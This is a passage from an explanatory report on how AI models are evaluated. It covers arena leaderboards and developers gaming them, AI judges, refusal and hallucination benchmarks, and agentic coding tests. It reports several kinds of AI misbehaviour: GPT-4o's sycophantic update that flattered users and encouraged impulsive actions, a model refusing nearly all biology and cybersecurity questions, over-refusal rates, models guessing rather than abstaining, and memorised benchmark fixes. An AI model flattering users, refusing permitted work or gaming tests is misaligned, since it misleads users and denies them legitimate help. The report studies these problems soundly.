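where s measures a feature such as length or the number of headings, and γ is the average effect of that feature on votes. Suppose an extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the left-hand side. A response that is 100 words longer than an equally good rival would then win 55% of votes, and the adjustment removes that advantage from the model's score. It cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, however, and it misses anything nobody thought to count, such as flattery.

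In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the arena that differed from the one it released to the public. The arena's operators wrote in a statement, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to Surge AI, the model answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but never gave the time. Surge AI also reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, including a vote for a response that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The company sells professional ratings, so it benefits if amateur ones seem unreliable, and some of the disagreements may be matters of taste.

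### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) objected more broadly that a company could test many variants on the arena and release the highest scorer, because the arena published scores only for released models. They found that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in the arena.

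This practice can raise a score in two ways. The first is luck, because among equally good variants, the one with the highest measured score has usually received more favorable votes by chance. The paper's estimates of the possible gain are inconsistent. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Arena replied that the spread between variants in the paper's simulation was arbitrary. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks as new votes come in.

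A rough calculation supports the operators' claim about luck. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest measured score would exceed their true score by about two standard errors on average. That is about 21 points if each score has a 95% margin of error of ±21 points, but only about 5 points if the margin is ±5.

Singh and colleagues also tried the practice themselves. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of about 20 points, so Arena is right that the gap is ordinary noise, but the result also shows that a difference of a few places in the ranking means little. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

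Real differences between variants matter more, because new votes do not remove them. A company that tests 27 variants learns which one voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The disagreement is about whether the voters' favorite is the best variant. Willison complained that the operators' first reply did not address this point, and that the system encourages companies to game the ranking. A developer who uses the arena to choose a model, even without intending to game the ranking, can no longer treat the arena score as an independent test of that model.

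Developers can also train on arena conversations, and some have far more of this data than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they fine-tuned a model, increasing the share of arena data in the training mixture from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

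Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with arena scores. But a correlation across many models does not guarantee that a model tuned on arena data would gain as much with human voters as it does on ArenaHard. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train for this style of prompt, but weaker evidence of how many places the model would rise in the arena ranking.

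In May 2025, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, published a revised policy that allows every developer to test several variants. If a developer tests more than ten in parallel, the released model's score stays "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive, to reduce the effect of luck on the score. The site also promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on the number of variants and a requirement that developers publish the scores of those they withdraw, but the policy includes neither.

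### AI judges, rubrics and tests of judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use AI judges. A judge can score one response, choose between two, or pick the best from a list. When it chooses between two, it may favor the response shown first or second, regardless of content. If a judge picks the first response in 60% of evenly matched pairs, a model whose responses are always shown first will appear to beat an equal rival 60% to 40%. Developers can correct this by running every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

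Swapping the order of the responses does not correct for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor text written by itself or a closely related model, because the favored text is present in both orders. Developers can check for self-preference by comparing the verdicts of judges from several companies with those of people. Test results are especially suspect when a company's own model is the only judge.

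Judges also make simple mistakes, such as miscounting words. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called TIR-Judge that can write and run short programs before it decides. They used about 26,000 preference pairs and rewarded the judge for choosing the better response. It was up to 7.7% better at choosing between two responses than judges that reason only in text. The gain applies mainly to things a program can check. The researchers rewarded the judge for not using tools when it assessed general helpfulness and safety.

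Researchers test reward models and AI judges with benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and PPE. Each item has a prompt and several responses, one of which is known to be better, and the score is the share of items on which the reward model or judge picks that response. On RewardBench 2, TIR-Judge, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's score. A judge with a high score may still be unsafe to use as a reward, because the benchmark's fixed set of responses may contain no examples of the exploits a model would learn in training. Microsoft AI therefore also tests its reward models on human-rated responses from its own training runs.

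A detailed rubric leaves less to the judge's taste. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria worth positive or negative points, and an AI judge decides which ones a response meets. In an invented example, a user describes chest pain. Advising emergency care earns 7 points, asking how long the pain has lasted earns 3, and recommending a drug without knowing the user's history loses 5. A response that advises emergency care but also recommends the drug gets 2 of the 10 available points, or 20%. On HealthBench Professional, a version of the test, Microsoft AI measured 35% for MAI-Thinking-1 and 38% for Sonnet 4.6. These scores show that both models have a lot of room to improve by physicians' standards, which a near-tie in a side-by-side test cannot show.

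### How a popular update went wrong

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes of the sycophancy in unusual detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor agreeable responses.

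The tests before release did not reveal the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new model. The company's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, so a change that won approval by pleasing people would tend to pass. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

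OpenAI's written guide for model behavior, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but it had little effect while one of the rewards favored sycophancy and no release test measured it. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B results are good.

An A/B test also captures only a user's immediate reaction. In its first post about the episode, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a thread on the company's forum). Someone who welcomes encouragement to quit a job may feel differently a month later, but the test doesn't record that change.

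### Whose preferences, and what raters cannot judge

Each preference score reflects the preferences of a particular group, and other groups may want different things. Microsoft AI's raters were native English speakers working through a vendor, while arena voters choose to visit a site for comparing chatbots. In its test on Chinese office work, DeepSeek praised V4-Pro for long, coherent narratives and criticized Opus 4.6 for relying on simplistic bullet points. Microsoft AI asks for short, easily scanned answers in its guide, which uses bullet points freely. A model tuned for one of these audiences could lose comparisons judged by the other.

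An average can also hide disagreement within a group. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each model beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The Bradley–Terry formula gives all three the same score and predicts even contests, although no pair is evenly matched. In its first post, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, OpenAI pointed out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. A developer can reduce this problem by reporting results separately for different groups of users and types of task, or by letting users choose a style.

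Raters are also limited by their knowledge and time. They can check a date or a quotation with a search engine, but a generalist cannot easily spot a missing exception in a tax memo or a subtle gap in a proof. Asking more generalists narrows the margin of error but does not correct a mistake they all make. Specialist work requires raters who could have written a good answer themselves, or a rubric written by people who could.

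## Measuring refusals and honesty

Developers need two measures each for refusals and honesty, one of harmful or false answers and one of useful answers lost to caution. If a test counted only harmful or false answers, a model that refused every request or answered "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect score despite being useless.

### Two ways to get a refusal wrong

Unsafe compliance means fulfilling a request that the model should refuse. Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request, often because it shares a topic or a few words with a harmful one. A parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs an answer, even though someone with bad intentions could ask the same thing. Both errors depend on the developer's written policy, so two developers can classify the same response differently.

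Microsoft AI uses two kinds of prompt to train MAI-Thinking-1 to avoid both refusing too much and helping too much. For harmful prompts, the model should either refuse fully or decline the unsafe part and offer a safe alternative. Borderline prompts touch on a sensitive subject but can be answered within the policy, so the model should help without hedging. AI judges check whether each response breaks the policy, engages as much as the prompt calls for, and has the right tone. A good response to someone in distress, for example, does not moralize or recount traumatic events back to them. The engagement score penalizes both errors, but a policy violation overrides every other score.

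To test the result, the company plots each model on a chart, with a pair of points for each of eight harm categories. The vertical axis shows the share of responses to highly sensitive prompts that a judge rates above 3 out of 5 for safety. The horizontal axis shows the share of low-risk prompts on which the model complies. Refusing, hedging and helping with only part of a harmless request all count as failures. A model that refused everything would sit in the top left corner, and the ideal model would sit in the top right.

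In five of the eight categories, Microsoft AI places MAI-Thinking-1 "above and/or to the right" of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest gains are in self-harm, elections and politics, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That wording also covers points that are higher but further left, which represent a safer model that refuses more harmless requests, so the five categories may include some trade-offs as well as clear wins. Microsoft AI also wrote the grading policy and trained its own model on it, while Sonnet 4.6 follows Anthropic's rules.

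Microsoft AI deliberately gave more weight to prompts that its model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, since these show where it can improve, so the percentages on the chart don't estimate how often either model fails in ordinary use. The pass mark for release is relative to recent training recipes rather than a fixed level of safety. The company plots safety against over-refusal and general quality for the recipes it tried in that cycle, and bases the pass mark on the point where further safety gains start to cause too much over-refusal or loss of quality.

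### Public tests of refusal

AIR-Bench covers risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies, and its judges use a different prompt for each category. Responses earn credit for engaging safely as well as for avoiding harm. Microsoft AI measured 88% for both MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6, although its chart shows that the two models differ in individual categories.

The Institute of Foundation Models tested K2-Horizon on a much broader set of 88 English tasks from 65 public datasets. For refusal tasks, the AI judge first identifies any harmful content in the response and only then compares it with the request. This order prevents the judge from passing a harmful answer because it opens with a disclaimer, or failing a refusal because the prompt was alarming.

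The largest K2-Horizon model scored 100% on AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, two older sets of harmful requests, so both tests are saturated. It complied with only 47.5% of prompts from OR-Bench Hard-1k and 50.5% of those from FalseReject, which are harmless but easy to mistake for harmful ones. With up to 200 prompts per task, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points. Both sets consist of difficult cases, so these results overstate how often the model refuses ordinary requests. The smaller K2-Horizon models had the same weakness, which the Institute attributes to the training recipe rather than to size.

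The model and its predecessor, K2-V2, have the same overall mean of 0.901, but their scores differ by type of task. K2-V2 scored higher on resistance to adversarial prompts (0.967 against 0.918) and much lower on the over-refusal tasks (0.637 against 0.800). Only ten of the 88 tasks measure over-refusal, so a plain average over tasks favors a model that refuses readily.

Refusals can also raise scores on tests that measure other qualities. One of the Institute's regional tests asks leading questions about the United Arab Emirates and scores the neutrality of the answers. K2-V2 scored 0.856 and K2-Horizon scored 0.818. However, a refusal automatically passes the criteria for balance, and K2-V2 refused 29.5% of the questions, compared with 12% for K2-Horizon.

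Results from adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to get past a model's refusals, should be reported separately. The Institute points out that a fixed set of prompts probably makes a model look safer than it is, because no attacker adapts to its responses. Safety filters also complicate comparisons between companies. In Microsoft AI's adversarial tests, the results for other companies' models include the effect of any filters those companies run around them, so they describe a product rather than a model alone.

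Over-refusal can distort capability benchmarks too. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer when Fable 5 declines, Vals AI published one set of scores that includes the older model's answers and another that counts every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis published only blended scores, in which Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks. A buyer needs the blended score to predict what users will receive and the stricter score to judge Fable 5 alone.

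How often a model should refuse may also depend on what it can do. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a later article from the same publisher, reports that Claude Opus 5 does not hand over biology and chemistry questions because Anthropic considers it less dangerous than Fable 5 in those areas. By that reasoning, a model can have a higher refusal rate because it is more capable, not only because it is badly tuned.

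### Knowing, hedging and declining

If a user asks what year a local library opened, a model may answer "1911", give that date but say it is unsure, or decline to give one. Knowing the date, expressing uncertainty and declining to answer are separate skills, so a more knowledgeable model is not necessarily more honest about what it doesn't know. A model's confidence is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Developers call a confident false statement a hallucination.

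SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, mainly measures knowledge, using difficult factual questions with short, unambiguous answers. Microsoft AI measured 31% for MAI-Thinking-1 and 29% for Sonnet 4.6, both well below V4-Pro's 57.9% in Max mode. These scores are plain accuracy, so a model that answers 31 of 100 questions correctly and declines to answer the rest gets the same score as one that answers the rest incorrectly.

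LongFact tests longer responses. An AI judge splits each response into claims and checks them, and the score, called precision, is the share of claims that are correct. MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 98%, which leaves little room for improvement. Precision also doesn't measure how much a response tells the user. A response with ten correct claims scores 100%, while one with 49 correct claims and one error scores 98%, although many readers would find the longer response more useful.

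*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) separates errors from admissions of ignorance, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. An AI grader sorts the answers into four groups. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention.

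If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers, the main scores are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right, so it is easy to misread. At the test's launch, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of the total. Haiku gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of the total. Although Haiku made far fewer errors, more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong if partially correct answers are set aside (56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku). Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs this last figure, which can be high even when the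 hallucination rate is low.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. Newer models score much higher, and GPT-6 Astra later led Artificial Analysis' public board, *All evaluations*, with 44. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected others, so scores from before and after are not comparable.

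On the revised test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%, though that score also includes answers from a fallback model. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, and before the revision another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Small models can store relatively few facts, so they almost certainly achieve these rates by often declining to answer, which is why a hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy.

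### What a wrong answer should cost

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary benchmarks encourage models to guess when they are unsure. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its expected score under plain accuracy is p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, and a model that guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, including GPQA, HLE and SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know".

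They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t = 0.75, an error costs three points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. The table shows the expected score for answering at other levels of confidence and other penalties. Abstaining always scores 0.

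| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (error costs 1) | t = 0.75 (error costs 3) | t = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. As Jackson and colleagues describe the test, though, its instruction to the models doesn't state the threshold, so a model that answers only when it is 80% sure will miss points it could have won. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated for this reason. Testers could then raise it and check whether the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also want developers to add thresholds to the main benchmarks, because a few specialized honesty tests cannot outweigh the many benchmarks that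 reward guessing.

The weights in a composite score can set how confident a model must be before answering improves its expected score, even if nobody chose that threshold. In its general index, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If a model has answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and has declined 40, answering one of the declined questions adds about 0.08 points to its index if the answer is right and subtracts 0.10 if it is wrong. Answering therefore improves its expected score once it is about 56% sure. This threshold is higher for models that answer more questions correctly, because each error is then a larger share of the questions they did not get right.

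The argument establishes an incentive to guess, but not how much of current models' hallucination it causes. GPT-5's launch result is consistent with this incentive, since the model kept guessing under an instruction that favored abstaining. The result is also consistent with a model overestimating its chance of being right. Changing the scoring rule corrects the incentive, but the model must still learn to estimate that chance accurately.

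### Rewarding five outcomes

Microsoft AI applies similar reasoning in training. It uses established factual questions, obscure ones, and questions with a false premise, which have no correct direct answer. It uses search to prepare reference answers in advance. An AI judge then rates each response for correctness and confidence, which gives five possible outcomes. The company describes how it ranks most of these outcomes but does not publish the values it assigns them, so the values in the last column are invented.

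| Outcome | Treatment in training | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | Highest reward | 1 |
| Unsure but correct | Reduced reward, to discourage needless hedging | 0.5 |
| No attempt | Neutral | 0 |
| Unsure and wrong | A milder penalty than for a confident error | −0.5 |
| Confident and wrong | Steepest penalty | −2 |

With these values, a model that is 60% sure should hedge, because a hedged answer has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, compared with 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for a confident one. Below 50% it should decline, and above 75% it should answer without hedging. The scheme can therefore teach a model when to hedge as well as when to decline, which a penalty on errors alone cannot do.

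The company's published scores give little evidence of whether this worked. Besides SimpleQA Verified and LongFact, the company reports results on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of popular misconceptions, on which MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 88%. None of these scores shows how often the model declines to answer or whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Teaching K2-Horizon to abstain

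The Institute of Foundation Models trained abstention directly and published a score for it. For the training data, a language model wrote factual questions from public documents, and automatic checks confirmed that the documents supported the answers. A language model then checked whether each question depended on an unstated source or date. Questions that did, such as those about a product's calories or an undated current statistic, received "I don't know" as their target answer. Questions about general or clearly dated facts kept their original answers.

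The Institute used these questions for both SFT and RL. For SFT, it generated four responses to each question and kept only those that were fully correct or abstained. For RL, the target was a real answer for half of the factual questions and an abstention for the other half.

| Target | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real answer | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Not possible | 1 | 0 |

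On a question that clearly has an answer, the model gains by guessing whenever it is more than 25% sure, so this reward is fairly tolerant of errors. Doubt about the question itself changes the calculation. If there is a probability s that the target is "I don't know", answering pays only when the model's chance of being right on an answerable question exceeds

$$0.25+\frac{s}{1-s}$$

which is 50% when s is 0.2. Once s passes about 0.43, the model should never answer. The reward therefore teaches caution about badly specified questions more strongly than caution about obscure facts.

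On AA-Omniscience, the share of questions answered correctly barely changed during post-training, while the share answered incorrectly fell from 65% to 19%. Non-hallucination in the table is 100% minus the hallucination rate, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Correct | Non-hallucination | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 23.5% | 15.1% | 65% |
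| RL specialist | 23.8% | 20.8% | 60% |
| Merged specialists | 24.5% | 34.9% | 49% |
| Released model, after SFT | 23.0% | 74.7% | 19% |

Most of the improvement came with the final round of SFT. The RL specialist accounts for only a small part, as expected from its tolerant reward. Two smaller K2-Horizon models, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, went through SFT without RL and still reached about 69% to 70% on non-hallucination. Keeping only correct answers and abstentions as training examples may therefore be enough to teach most of this behavior, although the Institute did not test the abstention data separately from the rest of the SFT mixture.

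Compared with other models, K2-Horizon is good at avoiding false answers but has less knowledge. The Institute published the first two columns below, and the net scores are calculated from them.

| Model | Correct | Non-hallucination | Net score, error costs 1 | Net score, error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.5% | 10.2% | −3 | −101 |
| Inkling | 41.6% | 32.3% | 2 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.1% | 60.6% | 17 | −31 |
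| K2-Horizon | 23.0% | 74.7% | 4 | −35 |
| MiniMax M3 | 16.7% | 81.6% | 1 | −29 |

GPT-5.6 Terra answers the most questions correctly but has the lowest net scores. Claude Sonnet 5 scores highest when each error cancels out one correct answer. MiniMax M3, which answers the fewest correctly, moves slightly ahead when each error cancels out three. Under that higher penalty, every model in the table would have scored better by never answering, but the models were not told about it and might have abstained more often if they had been.

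K2-Horizon's result may also overstate how honest the model is in ordinary use. The Institute generated its abstention examples with the same prompt that AA-Omniscience uses, which explicitly invites the model to abstain. The published scores don't measure how often K2-Horizon admits that it doesn't know when a user simply asks a question without that invitation.

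## Measuring agentic skill

Agentic skill is the ability to reach a goal by taking many actions in an environment. It covers coding in real software projects, calling tools (such as a function that cancels a booking), searching the web, operating a computer through its screen, and doing office work that produces a finished document or spreadsheet. One task often needs several of these. For example, an agent might look up prices online and write a short program to compare them.

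A harness is the software that connects the model to the environment and gives it tools, prompts and limits. In the harness that Microsoft AI used to train MAI-Thinking-1, the model reasons and requests an action. The harness carries it out in a sandbox (an isolated computer) and adds the output to the model's context before the next step. The attempt ends when the model stops requesting actions or reaches a limit on steps, context or time. Graders then score the whole attempt, and every step receives the same credit.

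### How a software repository becomes a coding task

Programmers usually submit a fix as a pull request, which is a proposed code change. It may link to an issue, which is a written report of the bug. If the pull request adds tests, a developer can give a model the issue and the old code, hide the new tests, and use them to grade the model's fix. Microsoft AI began with 102 million public pull requests. It kept those that the projects had accepted, that changed fewer than 15 files, that contained both code and tests, and that linked to an issue. About one in eighteen of these passed the later checks.

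| Stage | Tasks left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates after the first filters | 4.87 million | 100% |
| An AI agent built a working copy of the project | 2.08 million | 42.8% |
| The tests gave a usable signal | 745,452 | 15.3% |
| The task and grader passed a final check | 265,617 | 5.5% |

To get a signal, the company runs the project's tests twice, once with only the new tests added and once with the original fix added as well. Suppose an online shop's code crashes on orders that weigh nothing. Before the fix, the new test fails and 40 older tests pass. After the fix, all 41 pass. The new test is a fail-to-pass test, which shows whether the bug is gone, and the other 40 are pass-to-pass tests, which show whether the rest of the shop still works. A model that set every shipping cost to zero might pass the new test, but it would fail several of the old ones. If no test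 goes from fail to pass, the company discards the task.

In the final check, an empty change must fail and the original fix must pass, each over several trials. This removes tasks whose tests give different results from run to run, and tasks that need more memory or network access than the training system allows. The check confirms that the grader accepts the original fix, but a different correct fix might still fail.

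Vague issues make that more likely. Some contain little more than "fix things", and only the hidden tests specify the required behavior. Microsoft AI has an agent inspect each task and rewrite weak descriptions so that they match the tests without giving away the solution. It also has models write new problems and tests for working projects that came with poor tasks.

For general tool use, the company simulates the services an agent would call. Language models start from a plain-English description of, say, a travel agency, then write the functions, fill a database and create customer requests. The pipeline then checks the tasks by carrying out the intended actions. It has produced more than 150 environments and 130,000 tasks. A single environment often has over 50 tools, so choosing the right one is part of the task. Some requests need no tool, which discourages needless calls. Graders examine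 the database's final state, the agent's answer and its pattern of calls.

### The main tests and their scores

The two SWE-bench samples below come from the benchmarks themselves, and the rest are illustrations of the type of task.

| Test | Sample task | A high recent score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Make a diagram tool read Python type hints | 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5 |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Make a security scanner list installed macOS applications | 99.4%, Claude Opus 5 |
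| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Build an old program from source and fix the errors | 88.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| BFCL v3 | Call a weather function with the right city and date | 76%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| τ³-Banking | Help a customer dispute a payment within the bank's rules | 33.4%, Kimi K3 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Turn emailed orders into spreadsheet rows and calendar entries | 77.9%, Claude Fable 5 |
| BrowseComp | Identify an obscure paper from clues about its authors | 93.3%, Claude Mythos 5 with several agents |
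| OSWorld 2.1 (part of the set) | Change a setting in a desktop program with mouse and keyboard | 89.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance design project to a client's brief | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 |

R&D World (2026) collected the SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp scores from developers' own documents in June. Kimi, a team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published the terminal, banking and Toolathlon scores in July with its open model Kimi K3. The OSWorld and Remote Labor Index scores are from Anthropic's November product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Newer models have probably exceeded the older scores.

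Tests with longer tasks have partly replaced BFCL, which appears in neither Kimi's main table nor Anthropic's. In the τ-bench family, the agent talks to a simulated customer while following a company's written policy, and the grader checks what the agent changed in the database. The banking test remains hard for every model Kimi lists, with scores between 26.8% and 33.4%. Toolathlon has 108 tasks across 32 applications, according to Agentpedia. The Institute of Foundation Models reports that K2-Horizon scores 65.3% on Toolathlon's Verified version, ahead of the four open models the institute chose for comparison.

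Terminal-Bench tests realistic command-line work, such as compiling and debugging software (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, 2026). A Terminal-Bench score means almost nothing without the version number. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports on a model that scored 67.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 0% on Terminal-Bench 4. RL on coding tasks raised its Terminal-Bench 4 score to 7.6%, or about five of the 66 tasks, and its SWE-bench Pro score by 4.7 points.

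### Why developers stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts remove faulty problems from the original SWE-bench, and AI developers reported scores on it for nearly every major model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting those scores.

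One reason was that the tests rejected correct solutions. Engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In the diagram problem from the table, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests check features that are missing from the description.

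The other reason was contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data. The problems and their fixes are public. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall the fixes, each model reproduced details of some originals, in places word for word. A model that has memorized a fix can also supply the unstated function name, so contamination helps it pass tests that require that name.

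The later scores support this account. The 59.4% that the audit found faulty amounts to 82 problems. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, which means it failed only about 22 problems in the whole benchmark, so it must have passed at least about 60 of those 82. Good guesses about a project's conventions could explain some of these passes, but memorization is the simpler explanation for many.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to Pro because leading models were approaching the ceiling of the older tests (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Leading models' scores on Pro also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too, and the company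 withdrew its recommendation.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version of the benchmark. Software engineers reviewed tasks that AI agents had flagged. When an instruction was revised, a second engineer had to solve the task using only the new text. The team discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391. In the macOS task, for example, agents had reported an application as "Sample.app" while the hidden test expected "Sample". After the instruction was changed to require dropping ".app", the five systems checked all solved the task, which none had solved before.

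On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. The repair process may slightly favor Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because the team looked for faulty tasks partly by examining those two models' failures and so was more likely to miss faults that affected only other models. The weakest system tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 87.2%, so the benchmark is mainly useful for comparing cheaper models. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, the same systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0%. The repairs do not address memorization. The projects and their fixes are older than the models, so the models may have seen them in training.

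### Succeeding every time

An agent that issues refunds has to get them right every time, and pass@k is the wrong measure for that because a single success in k attempts is enough. The τ-bench family popularized a stricter one, written pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

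The fraction has the same form as the one in the pass@k formula, but its numerator counts the choices that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass@1 of 75%. Of the 70 ways to choose four trials, 15 contain no failures, so its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because with two failures every choice of four includes a success. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 32%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

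Testers calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results across the benchmark. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while one that solves every task in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^4 of 21%, although both have a pass@1 of 75%. The first agent is far easier to deploy because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

Individual runs vary a lot. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks. The task explained about 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. They attribute most of the remaining 65% to differences between runs. Yet Kimi and Anthropic do not give pass^k for agentic tests in their main tables, so anyone who needs dependable behavior will have to repeat the trials on their own tasks.

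### How the set-up changes a score

An agentic score measures a model together with its harness and the limits it runs under. Kimi K3's published notes are unusually detailed about these conditions. Most of K3's coding scores in the main table come from runs in Kimi Code, the team's own harness. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent, a small open harness that works with any model. On the team's internal coding test, it scored 72.9% in Kimi Code and 73.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code. K3's coding scores therefore don't seem to depend on Kimi Code.

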